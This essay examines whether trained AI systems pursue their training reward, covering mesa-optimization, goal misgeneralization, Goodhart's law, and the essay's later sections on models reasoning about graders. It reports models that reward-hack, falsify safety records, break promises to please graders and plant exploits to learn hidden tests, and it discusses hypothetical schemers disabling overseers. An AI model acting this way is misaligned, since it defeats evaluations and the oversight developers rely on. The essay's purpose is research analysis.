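Reinforcement learning makes an action more probable if it led to a high score, but this does not by itself show that the trained system pursues high scores. Biologists may be drawn to the same inference about organisms. Natural selection favours organisms with higher fitness, meaning those that leave more copies of their genes in later generations, so an animal can look as if it is trying to maximize its fitness.

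### A taste for sugar

In *The Psychological Foundations of Culture*, Tooby and Cosmides (1992) wrote that individual organisms are "best thought of as adaptation-executers rather than as fitness-maximizers". An adaptation is a trait that spread because it helped an organism's ancestors to reproduce. Natural selection makes some genes more common over many generations. It can't adjust one animal's behaviour to suit its situation, so each animal does what its inherited traits lead it to do.

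The LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors* illustrates the claim with taste buds. Sugar and fat were scarce, so our distant ancestors who liked ripe fruit and fatty meat were more likely to survive a famine, and their taste spread. Leaves reliably supplied vitamins and minerals, so craving leaves would have made little difference. In rich countries today, calories are cheap and many people eat too many of them. People whose diet has too many calories and too few vitamins go on liking cheeseburgers. If their taste buds tracked fitness, they would begin to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers disgusting. The taste could change if people who disliked sugar had more surviving children for many generations, but that would not change what anyone alive today enjoys.

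Deep Blue plays good chess by executing instructions, and one objection is that organisms may likewise maximize fitness by executing adaptations. The cases differ because Deep Blue's instructions make it evaluate the positions its moves lead to, so it can find a good move in a position nobody foresaw, while a taste bud has no mechanism for evaluating how many descendants a meal will lead to.

People can choose healthy food over food they find tastier, but they usually do so for their health, not to have more descendants. *Utility ≠ Reward* (Mikulik, 2019) notes that donating sperm or eggs would be far more popular if people cared directly about replication. Many people do want a family or a legacy, which is close to replication but not the same. Contraception shows the difference most clearly, because people use it to have sex without the reproduction that caused the desire for sex to evolve.

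### Organisms and natural selection as agents

Biologists still talk about the interests and strategies of animals. The philosopher Samir Okasha examined this practice in *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018) and distinguished two types of "agential thinking". In type 1, the agent is something that evolved, usually an organism. A biologist might say that a squirrel hides nuts in order to eat in winter. In type 2, the agent is natural selection. Veit (2021), in *Samir Okasha's Philosophy*, gives the example of popular accounts in which "mother nature" chooses the best traits and discards the worst.

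Okasha thinks that type 1 is justified when an organism has *unity of purpose*, which means that its traits evolved because they contribute to a single overall goal, normally its fitness. The squirrel doesn't have to know anything about winter. According to *Concepts of agency in biology*, a summary of a later paper by Okasha, biologists treat organisms *as if* they were agents to understand how evolution shaped them, and leave open whether they really are. Unity of purpose can fail when genes compete within one body. Some male mice carry a stretch of DNA that they pass to far more than half of their offspring, although two copies can kill or sterilize a mouse. It makes little sense to ask what such a mouse is trying to achieve by carrying it.

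Okasha is more sceptical about type 2, partly because natural selection does not reliably make a population fitter. If every tree in a forest is 10 metres tall and a mutant grows to 11, the mutant gets more light than its neighbours, and its descendants spread until every tree is 11 metres tall. Each tree then gets the same light as at the start but puts more resources into wood, so it produces fewer seeds. An agent choosing the fittest forest would have kept the shorter trees.

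Other writers disagree about how to judge this way of thinking. Gardner (2019), reviewing the book, complains that Okasha asks how well the idea of an agent describes organisms, when scientists need to know whether it leads to testable hypotheses. *Agential thinking* reports a sharper dispute. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith accused biologists of "Darwinian Paranoia", and Daniel Dennett replied that Godfrey-Smith had offered neither good examples nor an extended argument.

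Type 1 thinking is compatible with the claim that organisms are adaptation-executers. In the conditions in which a trait evolved, an organism that executes it will behave much as if it were pursuing fitness. The two descriptions lead to different predictions only when conditions change.

### Two objectives in one formula

Hubinger and colleagues describe a similar situation in machine learning. Assume that a network does search for good actions (the evidence on this is mixed) and that it always finds the best policy by its own mesa-objective. Training then solves one optimization problem that contains another:

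$$\theta^{*}=\operatorname{arg\,max}_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}\big[O_{\text{base}}(\pi_{\theta})\big],\qquad \pi_{\theta}=\operatorname{arg\,max}_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}\big[O_{\text{mesa}}(\pi\mid\theta)\big]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $\pi$ for a policy and $\mathbb{E}$ for an average over situations. The first equation describes training, which keeps the weights whose policy scores best by the base objective. The second describes the network, which follows the policy that scores best by the mesa-objective in its weights. Training scores only the behaviour that the mesa-objective produces, so two networks with different mesa-objectives but the same behaviour get the same score.

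Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that learns to navigate mazes. It gets a reward of 1 for reaching a door, and every door in training is red, so an agent that looks for doors and one that looks for red things do equally well. Later the agent enters mazes with blue doors and red objects that aren't doors. Mikulik lists three possible outcomes. The agent might go to the blue doors, it might fail and walk into walls, or it might navigate skillfully to the red objects. In the third case, its abilities have carried over to the new mazes but the intended goal has not.

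Hubinger and colleagues call a network *robustly aligned* if its mesa-objective still agrees with the base objective in new situations, and *pseudo-aligned* if the two agree only on the training data. Making the mesa-objective match the base objective is the *inner alignment* problem, while choosing a base objective that matches what the programmers want is the *outer alignment* problem. In the maze, the base objective is to reach a door, which is what the programmers want, so the outer problem is solved, but the agent may still go to a red box.

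To see how training selects between the two agents, suppose the programmers change one in every hundred training mazes so that it has a blue door and a red box.

| What the network looks for | Score with only red doors | Score with one changed maze in 100 | Score with only blue doors and red boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| doors | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| red things | 1 | 0.99 | 0 |

When all the doors are red, both agents score the same on the base objective, so which one training produces depends on things such as the starting weights. With the changed maze, training favours the agent that looks for doors. But suppose doors are harder to recognize than colours, and the door-seeker therefore gets lost in two mazes out of a hundred. It then scores 0.98, and training favours the agent that looks for red things, even with the changed maze.

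### Reasons to expect a substitute goal

Training might produce a proxy for the base objective for several reasons. One is that many objectives usually fit the training data. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a button that is the only way to turn on a lamp, which lights ten seconds later. An agent that wants light and one that wants to press the button will both press it as often as they can. Training selects agents by their behaviour, so it can't separate these two, even if the reward arrives when the lamp comes on and its timing shows that the reward is for the light.

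A proxy can also reduce the computation needed to choose an action. A child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that a stubbed toe might slightly reduce its chances of having children twenty years later. Humans don't need this calculation because they evolved to care directly about things that usually affect fitness, such as avoiding pain. Hubinger and colleagues therefore expect that a penalty on running time, which makes networks less likely to search, would also make proxies more likely in any networks that do search.

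A proxy may also be simpler to describe. Early humans could see and smell food, but they could not perceive DNA, so they would have needed an inborn model of genetics to pursue fitness directly. Finally, a network may have to learn how its actions affect a proxy before it benefits from learning how the proxy affects the base objective. In that case, it might become good at pursuing the proxy first and become robustly aligned only later, if at all.

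Hubinger and colleagues use cleaning robots to show how a proxy can fail. A robot that wants to sweep dusty floors will clean a room, but it has a reason to scatter the dust again if it discovers that it can. A robot that wants dust in its vacuum cleaner may start on the soil in a potted plant. A third robot wants as little matter as possible to exist, and cleans only because it wrongly believes that vacuuming destroys dirt. If it learned some physics, it would stop cleaning and might do harm instead.

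In 2019 nobody had measured how strong the pressures described in these arguments were, and Hubinger and colleagues said there was no complete theory of when pseudo-alignment occurs. Engineers can work against pseudo-alignment by varying the training data, as in the changed maze.

### Two claims about reward

In *Utility ≠ Reward*, Mikulik calls whatever a system pursues its "utility" and argues that this need not be the reward used to train it. His main reason is that a policy, like the one that drives the vehicle up the hill, normally acts without access to the reward, which arrives only afterwards. He concludes that the reward function can't itself be the policy's objective, and that the policy contains at best an accurate representation of it. He does not claim that every trained agent has a goal, although he guesses that highly capable ones will.

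A student can aim for a high mark without seeing the marking scheme, by guessing what the examiner likes. Similarly, a network could contain a model of the program that scores it and choose whatever it predicts will score well. Reward would then be its goal in the ordinary sense, even though the reward comes after the choice.

*Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) goes further, predicting that agents trained by deep reinforcement learning will not come to value the reward signal for its own sake as their main goal. It also argues that designers should think of reward as something that changes the network, rather than as a measure of how good outcomes are, and should choose rewards for the habits of thought they build. Turner calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it would reliably choose getting reward without finishing the task over finishing the task without reward. A note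 added in 2023 limits the essay to methods that directly adjust a policy according to the scores of its actions.

Turner imagines a person who trains a robot by pressing a button whenever the robot puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens the calculations that led to the action, which were probably about trash and cans. If the robot has never chosen an action because of the button, it has no calculations about the button to strengthen. A critic might say the robot could have been thinking about reward all along. Turner answers that if the room is blue, the robot could just as well have been thinking about blue walls, and asks why we should consider either possibility.

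The size of a reward doesn't matter if the agent never receives it. Suppose putting trash away earns a reward of 1 and seizing the button would earn 100, but the robot's chance of trying to seize it is one in a million per trial. In 10,000 trials, the robot has only about a 1% chance of trying even once. Until it does, the reward of 100 has no effect on the weights. Some theorems guarantee that learning will find the policy with the most reward, but as Turner points out, they assume that the learning method takes account of every action, however remote or disastrous.

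He also rejects the common argument that because training selects for high reward, it must produce agents that want reward. Evolution selected for fitness but did not produce fitness-maximizers, so the inference isn't valid in general. Training also selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward, such as reaching the door or the red thing.

Turner's final argument is that a clever robot that cared about trash would leave the button alone, because pressing it would train the robot to care about the button instead. People avoid addictive drugs for a similar reason. But Quintin Pope, another researcher, pointed out that such a robot might still want control of the button, to stop people from changing its goals.

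Some of the disagreement about the essay arises because "the agent's target" can mean either what the training algorithm optimizes or what the resulting policy pursues. The algorithm pushes reward upwards, but the policy may pursue something else or nothing. It is natural to call reward the target of a system that plans with an explicit reward function, but Turner's prediction concerns systems without such a built-in planner.

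Turner has since stopped applying one of his arguments to language models. In 2022 he assumed that an agent would acquire other goals before it knew anything about reward. But a language model first learns from text, some of which is about reinforcement learning. It therefore already has the concept of reward when its own reinforcement learning begins, and that training can strengthen calculations that use the concept. Turner still predicts that ordinary training won't produce a reward optimizer.

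### Running past the coin

The best-known experiment on these questions uses CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs and jumps past obstacles. In 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues rewarded agents for reaching a coin that was always at the right end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agents still avoided the obstacles and ran to the right end, often without collecting the coin. This is Mikulik's third outcome, which researchers call *goal misgeneralization*. The result also modestly supports Turner's prediction, since a reward optimizer that understood the game would have gone back for the coin.

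The CoinRun experiment doesn't show that the agents had a mesa-objective. A network that had learned only "go right and jump over obstacles" would have done the same, without comparing any plans. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) mentions CoinRun together with a program for diagnosing pneumonia that had learned to recognize which hospital took an X-ray. The program relied on a proxy, but few people would say it wanted to find hospitals. The experimenters also deliberately placed the coin so that the goal was ambiguous, so the result shows that goal misgeneralization can happen but not how often ordinary training leads to it.

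### Language models and their graders

A program that scores a model's answers during training is called a grader. For a language model that knows about graders, a possible proxy is the grader's approval. The *behavioral selection model*, which Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris proposed in December 2025, is a way to think about which motives training might produce. It asks which patterns of thought lead to actions that cause training to keep those same patterns. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* describes three answers:

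- A *fitness-seeker* wants to be selected, or wants something close to that, such as reward.
- A *schemer* wants something else in the long run and seeks selection as a way to gain the power to get it.
- A *kludge* has a collection of narrower aims that happened to work in training, such as flattering users or making tests pass.

The best versions of all three behave identically in training, because each does whatever training selects for most strongly, but they could behave very differently later. In a situation without a grader, a schemer might try to disable its human or automated overseers, whereas a kludge would be unlikely to pursue such an unfamiliar strategy competently. The model doesn't determine which of them a developer will get. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* calls reward-seeking a natural hypothesis because it is a simple goal that requires no unnecessary reasoning about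 how to achieve something else. This argument depends on the assumption that gradient descent favours simple goals.

Some evidence comes from what models write before they answer. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) examines versions of OpenAI's o3 taken during reinforcement learning, before any safety training. As training continued, the model wrote more about how someone might score or monitor its answers, even in tests where its reasoning did not get longer. In alignment tests, the share of answers in which it wrote that its alignment was being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* reports that the model also came to favour hints about what would earn reward over direct instructions.

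A model can think about a grader without wanting its approval. Schoen and Nitishinskaya say that such reasoning is not harmful in itself, and that successful cheating remained very rare throughout the training they studied. In one test, the model became much more concerned with oversight, but its rate of bad behaviour ended up about where it had started. *Models may behave differently in graded episodes* questions whether the published transcripts support Schoen and Nitishinskaya's interpretation.

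A model's writing is also an incomplete record of what it computes. In a test that gives the model an incentive to falsify safety records, reasoning about oversight appeared in 54.9% of answers late in this stage of training but in only 2.7% of the released o3's answers. Falsification fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't yet tell whether the model's reasoning changed or it just stopped writing that reasoning down.

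### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark and colleagues therefore tested the models' actions instead of their words. The usual difficulty is that the grader normally approves of what users and developers want, so both motives lead to the same answer. They separated the two by training copies of a model on thousands of invented documents. One copy learned that the grader prefers one thing and OpenAI's leadership the opposite, while the other copy learned the reverse. They measured how far the model's behaviour followed the grader by subtracting one rate from another:

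$$R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

Here $R(G_f, D_{\neg f})$ is how often the model does $f$ when it has learned that the grader $G$ wants $f$ and the developer $D$ does not. The difference is about zero if the model ignores both and negative if it follows the developer.

Højmark and colleagues tested an early and a late version of o3, from the same stage of training, on a coding task that can't be completed without a certain tool. In the test, the model has to promise a supervisor that it will not use that tool.

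| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when the grader wanted the task completed | Broke its promise when the grader wanted honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

They also used matters of taste, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in code. Over 14 coding tests, the model's tendency to follow the grader rose during training, although the rise was weak or uncertain on some tests. Its preferences between the other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed much less. This makes it less likely that the rise occurred only because later versions were better at absorbing the documents.

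To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three other models, each to please a known party. The method mostly identified the right party. But the model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader on three of four tests, as had the original model before this training. A change in the score over time is therefore better evidence than a single model's score. In two models that other researchers had trained to cheat on tests, the average shift towards the grader rose from 33 to 86 points in one and from 2 to 15 in the other.

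These results show that reinforcement learning can make a model more responsive to what it believes the grader wants. They don't contradict Turner's prediction as he defines it. A model that breaks a promise in order to complete a task is choosing both reward and task completion over honesty, while a reward optimizer would give up the task for the reward. Højmark and colleagues use "reward-seeking" more broadly, to include models that seek approval only as a means to another end. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic gave a model chances to rewrite its own reward function, and it did so in well under 1% of trials.

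Still, the broader kind of reward-seeking would be a problem for developers. If a model is honest because it thinks the grader rewards honesty, passing an honesty test is weak evidence of how it will behave when it believes nobody is checking. Some models already try to find out how they will be scored. Højmark and colleagues cite an evaluation by METR, an organization that tests AI systems, in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol put exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a task's hidden tests.

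### The same reward with different results

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied what else a model learns when it learns to cheat. They gave a model descriptions of ways to cheat on programming tasks, such as making a test pass without solving the problem. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on tasks where these tricks worked. The model learned to cheat and also behaved worse in situations unrelated to the tricks.

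Bad behaviour spread much less when the instructions during training said that cheating was acceptable. The tricks still earned reward, so we could not have predicted the difference from the reward alone. This supports Turner's second claim, that we should ask what a reward strengthens in the network. Perhaps cheating strengthens a general willingness to deceive people only when it goes against instructions.

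*The persona selection model* (Anthropic, 2026) offers a related explanation. A language model learns from human text to imitate many kinds of character, and later training makes it play a particular one, the helpful assistant. On this account, rewarding a model for cheating makes it more likely to play a character who cheats and has the other faults that go with cheating. Anthropic's summary leaves open whether later training also gives a system goals that don't belong to any character, and whether the account will hold as that training becomes longer and more intensive.

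Schoen and Nitishinskaya ran some of MacDiarmid and colleagues' tests on o3 and found no bad behaviour of this kind. This may be because o3 had seldom succeeded in cheating during the training they studied. It may also have started with different habits from the model MacDiarmid and colleagues tested. None of these experiments shows that the effect must occur.

### How far evolution is a guide

The most prominent recent case for taking evolution as a guide is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. They argue that nobody could have predicted what humans would want just from knowing that natural selection favours reproduction. Someone might have guessed that humans would like energy-rich food, but ice cream would have been much harder to predict, and sucralose, a sweetener that people value partly because it provides almost no energy, harder still. Yudkowsky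 and Soares expect a powerful AI's preferences to be related to its training in a similarly indirect way. Its power could let it satisfy those preferences in ways that were absent from its training and that leave no room for humans.

Pope objected to this use of evolution in 2023. Evolution changes the genome, which sets up a brain's learning process and basic rewards, but a person's particular desires develop during life. Our ancestors did not love ice cream because they never tasted it, while people today love it because they ate it and their brains rewarded them. In Pope's view, ancient and modern people learned separately, from different experiences, so they should not be treated as one mind that learned a goal in one environment and then pursued a strange version of it in another. A developer who doesn't want an AI to love ice cream can choose not to reward it for eating ice cream.

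*Two notions of a goal* (2025) argues that, apart from a few inborn behaviours such as suckling, humans have to learn which situations to aim for, so we need to explain how feedback produces goals within a single lifetime, whatever evolution did before that.

In 2020, Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain with AI safety in mind, proposed a different comparison, in which one part of the brain learns about the world and makes plans, while older parts send it signals throughout life that make some plans more attractive. He called the learning part a *steered optimizer*. Evolution can't correct a person who begins to pursue the wrong thing, but these older parts can respond within seconds. If developers build AI systems like this, they could keep adjusting a system's goals while it learns. The comparison with evolution would fit such systems less well, but the danger would remain, because the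 signals might be badly designed, and a system that understood them might resist further steering.

Hubinger and colleagues relied on evolution less than their critics sometimes suggest, calling it an "evocative analogy" and, to some extent, an existence proof. Evolution can serve as an existence proof even if Pope is right about how desires develop, since one case is enough to show that selecting for something does not guarantee a product that pursues it. Turner also needs only this from evolution. But one case can't show how often the same thing will happen in machine learning, where developers choose the training data and can repeatedly test and change a system.

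The comparison may also be misleading in the opposite direction. Humans learned about genes far too late to evolve a desire for fitness based on that knowledge, but language models learn about graders before reinforcement learning starts. A model could therefore come to pursue its selection criterion more directly than humans did. The experiments on o3 suggest that this is happening to some extent, although the grader's approval is only a proxy for what the developers wanted.

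Genes and rewards don't fully explain human motivation either. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* attributes much of it to cultural evolution and expects something similar in AI systems once they are coherent and stable enough. It adds that an AI system's own reflection and deliberation might be the main cause of its motives. A system whose weights are fixed after training has less opportunity for such lasting changes, but systems that remember their past work, exchange messages with other copies and continue to learn could acquire goals that training didn't select for.

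## What mistakes follow from confusing the process with the product?

Suppose a visitor sees a caretaker open the 20-switch lock in ten seconds every morning. The visitor might conclude that the caretaker is good at opening locks, but the caretaker may only be copying the setting from the card. Both explanations fit what the visitor has seen, and their predictions differ only when a locksmith changes the setting. People often make similar guesses about organisms, institutions and AI systems from good results alone.

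### Treating a selected thing as a planner

Douglas (2026) argues in *Optimisation: Selective versus Predictive* that many familiar errors are versions of this one. When something is very good at achieving an outcome, predictions about how to achieve that outcome may guide its behaviour, or selection may have shaped the behaviour because it led to that outcome. A hacker who breaks into a secure system is an example of the predictive kind, and bacteria that resist an antibiotic are an example of the selective kind. Many cases are mixed. Dog breeders, for example, choose the parents but can't design the puppies.

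Douglas's distinction differs slightly from the one between optimizers and optimized things, because it also counts a thing as predictive if its designer makes predictions. A bottle cap is therefore in the same category as the hacker, although it predicts nothing. The extension makes sense because an engineer can design the cap for conditions no cap has been exposed to, such as a new kind of bottle, whereas selection can only work with conditions that have already occurred.

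According to Douglas, people who overlook selection overestimate how well its product will cope with new circumstances, assume that the product intends its results, and underestimate the computation that produced it.

An optimized system may not look for a new solution when circumstances change. For example, a strain of bacteria may carry an enzyme that breaks down penicillin. If doctors switch to an unrelated drug, the bacteria still make the enzyme, which no longer helps, and they die unless some happen to carry another defence. A hacker, by contrast, looks for another way in after finding that a company has changed its passwords.

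A change like the switch of drugs can show which of these a system resembles, but the results don't always fit the rule that selected things generalize "pretty poorly". Gradient descent produced Ruoss and colleagues' chess network, yet the network solved thousands of unfamiliar puzzles. A planner does well only where its model of the world is accurate, as Douglas acknowledges. It is a mistake to assume that a system will cope with a change just because it has always achieved the result so far.

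Douglas has also described a system, the decision transformer, that people could easily mistake for a planner. It is a network that learns to predict recorded behaviour, such as games. To make it play, someone specifies that the player will win and then carries out whatever move the network predicts. The network has no utility function and does not always choose the move most likely to lead to a win.

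Suppose that half the games in the records begin with move A and half with move B. Move A wins only if the player finds a difficult follow-up, which one player in ten does. Move B wins half the time. In 200 games, A then wins 10 times and B wins 50 times, so given that the player won, the network will predict A one time in six. A planner would always play A if it could find the follow-up, and always B if it couldn't. The network mixes the two because it predicts what winners did, without working out what would make it win.

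Assuming intent affects whom people blame. Douglas mentions political extremists who say somebody designed the system to stop ordinary people from ever owning a house. He thinks they are often right that circumstances work against them, but overestimate how much of this is designed. They may then see more malice than exists, or imagine a group that could simply decide to change things.

Suspecting that someone planned an outcome is not always a mistake, since some outcomes are planned. We can test the suspicion by asking who would act if the outcome began to change. If rents fell and landlords met to push them up again, that would be evidence of a plan. But if landlords who charge low rents tend to go out of business, rents can stay high without anybody intending it.

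Whether a language model's bad behaviour is intentional affects which safeguards would work. Douglas asks how far selection explains flattery and deliberate underperformance on tests, but leaves the question open. A perfect lie detector would expose a model that flattered users as a strategy, but not one that training had led to sincerely overrate their ideas. Douglas makes a similar point about AI characters that spread between conversations. If developers learn to screen out malicious intentions, selection will still favour harmless intentions and genuine beliefs that happen to spread well. For example, characters that express distress about being shut down might become common because people protect them, whether or not the distress is real.

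People can also easily overlook computation that has already taken place. Douglas points out that people often didn't know why their methods of preparing food worked. Cooks in Mexico and Central America traditionally boiled maize with lime, which makes its niacin available to the body. When people elsewhere adopted maize without this step, many who ate little else developed pellagra, a disease caused by a lack of niacin. Douglas therefore advises reformers to estimate how much optimization has gone into a tradition before abolishing it, even if nobody can explain its use.

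Such an estimate can also give us reason to doubt a tradition. There may be little optimization behind a custom if nobody ever had a chance to compare it with alternatives, and a custom that worked under past conditions may now do harm. The estimate is easier for trained networks because engineers keep records. Ruoss and colleagues' network chooses a chess move in a single pass, but its training data came from an enormous amount of searching by Stockfish.

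### Does gradient descent select?

A reader of Douglas's essay doubted that gradient descent is a selective process. In natural selection, members of a population vary, some die, and the survivors reproduce. Gradient descent has no pool of candidates, so nothing competes or is rejected. The reader also cited experiments in which language models trained by evolutionary methods behaved differently from those trained by gradient descent.

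Another reader replied that both processes move through an enormous space of designs in small steps, with little or no foresight. In this view, gradient descent uses the slope of the loss to select among all possible next steps.

The reply is good enough for Douglas's use of the idea. Gradient descent uses the slope to predict how a tiny change in the weights will affect the loss. But it does not predict what the finished network will do in situations unlike the training data, and that kind of foresight separates an engineer from natural selection. The objection still matters for claims that depend on having a population. Tall and short trees can compete for light, but an ordinary training run has only one current set of weights.

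A single activity can also combine selection and prediction. One reader gave the example of an art contest, where the organizer predicts that the contest will turn up good art, the contest selects, and the artists predict what will win. Training a language model can have the same structure. Developers predict that a certain reward will produce a useful assistant, gradient descent adjusts the weights, and the model may come to predict what its grader will approve of. It would be a mistake to attribute the developers' intentions to the model, or to assume that the model can't plan because gradient descent doesn't.

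### Inert things with large effects

The opposite mistake is to conclude that a thing is harmless because it doesn't search. The card from the lock example is ink on paper and has no goals. But if the lock protects a store of poisons, the card is dangerous in the wrong hands, more so than a search program that needs twelve days.

*Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* (Veedrac, 2022) illustrates this point with a story about a language model. The model has no wants and no memory between runs, and in one run it can do only about ten seconds' worth of human thought. Its training never rewarded plans that span several runs. Its owner concludes that it is safe and asks how best to get a lot of paperclips by tomorrow. The model suggests buying them online. When the owner asks for a better way, the model writes a short program that prompts a language model for ideas, prompts it again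 for code to carry out each idea, and runs the code.

The owner doesn't run the program, but the story imagines what could happen if he did. The program might crash, or it might order far too many paperclips. But one of the runs might detect that the others are badly coordinated and write a better version of the program. Later versions could spread to other computers, store their results in a database and shut down less organized copies. The result would be a powerful search for paperclips built around an unchanged model. Nobody trained the model to start such a search. It produced the program because training had made it good at answering questions and the program was a good answer.

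Veedrac thinks the danger comes from very good solutions, and that agents are dangerous because such solutions tend to use them. Rules about the model's behaviour don't remove the danger. If the owner forbids the model to call itself, it can recommend calling a different model. If he asks only for advice about a paperclip factory, it may help him invent self-replicating machines that could kill everyone if somebody sent them the wrong instructions. If he gives those up and asks only for improvements to existing technology, he may get much better computers, which somebody else could then use to build a dangerous AI.

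The story's beginning is now ordinary, since developers sell products that call a language model repeatedly and run the code it writes. The later events are harder to judge, because the story shows how they could follow from one another but not how likely they are. It also assumes that the general skill a model gains in training will lead it to much better answers than those it was trained on.

Veedrac also acknowledges an advantage of a system that only answers. The owner in the story can decline to run the program, and the model does nothing about it. An intelligent agent that wanted the program to run might try to change his mind. So it is reasonable to think that the absence of search removes one source of danger, though it would be a mistake to conclude that the output is safe.

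Many highly optimized outputs are harmless. Measuring a metal bar to the nearest atom might require remarkable technology, but the result is just a number. The usual explanation is that only one number is right, which leaves almost no room for optimization, while a request for a plan leaves a great deal. To judge whether an output could be dangerous, we should therefore ask how many different outputs would count as good answers, and what someone could do with the worst of them.

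### The case for bounded services

Drexler (2019) observes in *Reframing Superintelligence* that people who study superintelligence usually imagine a mind that pursues goals as a rational agent, whereas actual AI systems come out of research and development and perform tasks. LessWrong's *AI Services (CAIS)* defines an AI service, in Drexler's sense, as a system that delivers bounded results for some task, using bounded resources in bounded time. In a talk at EA Global (2018), Drexler predicted that such systems could eventually automate all human tasks, piece by piece. Agents would be one product among many, and EA Forum's *Comprehensive AI Services* describes agency in his model as an optional capability.

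Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2019) gives the example of a superintelligent Google Translate, which would catch subtleties that even native speakers miss. Building it might take an enormous amount of optimization, but its job would still be to translate the text it receives. The original text could already do most of the harm that a good translation could.

Drexler and Veedrac agree that a very capable system need not be an agent, but they disagree about whether limits on a task also limit its effects. A time limit on a service does not apply to the people and machines that use its output. Translating a page and writing a page of code can take the same time and computing power, but the code can go on running for years.

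They also make different assumptions about what good answers involve. In Veedrac's story, the best answers to a broad request involve powerful means, such as building more AI. If developers can divide broad requests into narrow tasks whose answers people can check, the bounded approach looks much safer. But a person or a system still has to plan that division.

Finally, the argument depends on how customers use the services. One company might have an engineer review every plan before anyone carries it out, while a competitor connects the planning service directly to a service that places orders. The competitor would have built something like Veedrac's program, but examining the parts one at a time would not reveal this, because each part meets the definition of a bounded service.

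### The same bad score in training and at run time

Outputs can also go wrong because a search used a poor measure of what people wanted. Researchers call this Goodhart's law, after an economist's remark that statistical patterns tend to break down when people use them for control. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, describe it as relying on a metric so heavily that further optimization is useless or harmful. They distinguish four types:

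- In the *regressional* type, the candidate with the best score owes part of its score to errors in the measurement.
- In the *extremal* type, the metric is a good guide in ordinary conditions but not at extreme values.
- In the *causal* type, changing the metric does not change the thing people care about, or breaks the connection between the two.
- In the *adversarial* type, somebody with different aims exploits the metric.

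These problems differ depending on where optimization takes place. In 2019 David Manheim applied Demski's distinction between selection and control to the building of a rocket. Engineers begin by comparing designs and flight paths on a computer. The search may find a path that saves fuel by passing close to the sun, where the astronauts would burn, or it may find an efficient shape with no room for them. Such mistakes do little harm at this stage if somebody notices them. Tests of real rockets can cause lasting problems, since debris from many launches could make later ones more likely to fail.

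The guidance program has only one attempt in flight. It uses a simplified model of the physics to keep the rocket near a path the engineers chose, and it probably can't choose a new one. If something happens that the model leaves out, the program will still steer by the model. Manheim tentatively concluded that regressional and extremal errors are especially troublesome in selection, and causal errors in control.

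Demski replied that the idea of a proxy might apply only to selection, apart from some causal cases. A selection process receives a score for each candidate, and we can compare this score with what the makers of the process wanted. A controller may not contain a score, so there may be nothing to compare. He soon withdrew this suggestion but still thought the idea was more complicated to apply to controllers. Both writers said their conclusions were uncertain.

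A small calculation shows one way in which the place matters. Two delivery firms score routes by the travel time on the same map. One candidate route in every thousand includes a bridge that no longer exists, and this makes it look faster than any real route. The first firm uses the score once, to choose a fixed route that its van will drive every day. This is like training, which uses a score to choose weights that then stay the same. The second firm gives its van a program that compares new candidates for every delivery. If a search compares $n$ routes, it picks an impossible one with probability

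$$1-0.999^{\,n}$$

| Routes compared | Chance of choosing an impossible route |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 10,000 | 99.995% |

If both firms compare 1,000 routes, their expected losses are equal but take different forms. The first firm has a 63% chance of choosing a route that its van can never get through. One trial drive would reveal the problem, and the firm could then choose another route. The second firm will lose about 63% of its deliveries, with failures and successes in no particular order.

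The second firm's problem can also appear after testing. Suppose the firm tests the program on 20 deliveries, using a computer so slow that it compares only 10 routes each time. The program has an 82% chance of passing all 20 tests. The firm then buys a computer that can compare 1,000 routes, and most deliveries begin to fail, although nobody has changed the map, the score or the program. A faster computer in the first firm's van would make no difference, because the van's route is already fixed.

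On the other hand, the second firm can recover more easily once somebody corrects the map, because the program will use the new map for the next delivery, while the first firm has to choose its route again. Correcting the map before either firm begins its search helps both equally, so it isn't always a mistake to treat the two cases alike.

More search does harm here because an impossible route looks faster than every real one. If the map's errors only made some roads look a minute faster than they are, comparing more routes would soon stop helping but would do little harm.

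A trained network that searches could have both kinds of problem, since training selects the network by one score and the network selects its actions by another. Manheim suggested several ways an inner system might fail its designers. It might have a simpler model than the process that selected it, and treat as constant something that the outer process models as variable. It might instead be more capable than that process and find options that its designers' model left out. The two might also measure different things under the same name, as when a designer measures temperature at the wall and a heating system measures it at the floor.

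Feedback can reduce such gaps. If self-driving cars send records of their trips to the developer, further training can correct errors that appeared on the road. But the correction comes after the errors, so it can't undo any crashes they caused.

### If only outcomes matter

A remark in *Optimization* appears to support the view that these distinctions don't matter if we care only about whether an AI system causes a disaster. Yudkowsky imagines people who call an AI "mechanical" and therefore not really intelligent. If it then hacks into the internet, builds molecular machines and wipes out humanity, those people die anyway. He adds that an AI with little ability to steer the future can't do much harm or much good, whatever we call it.

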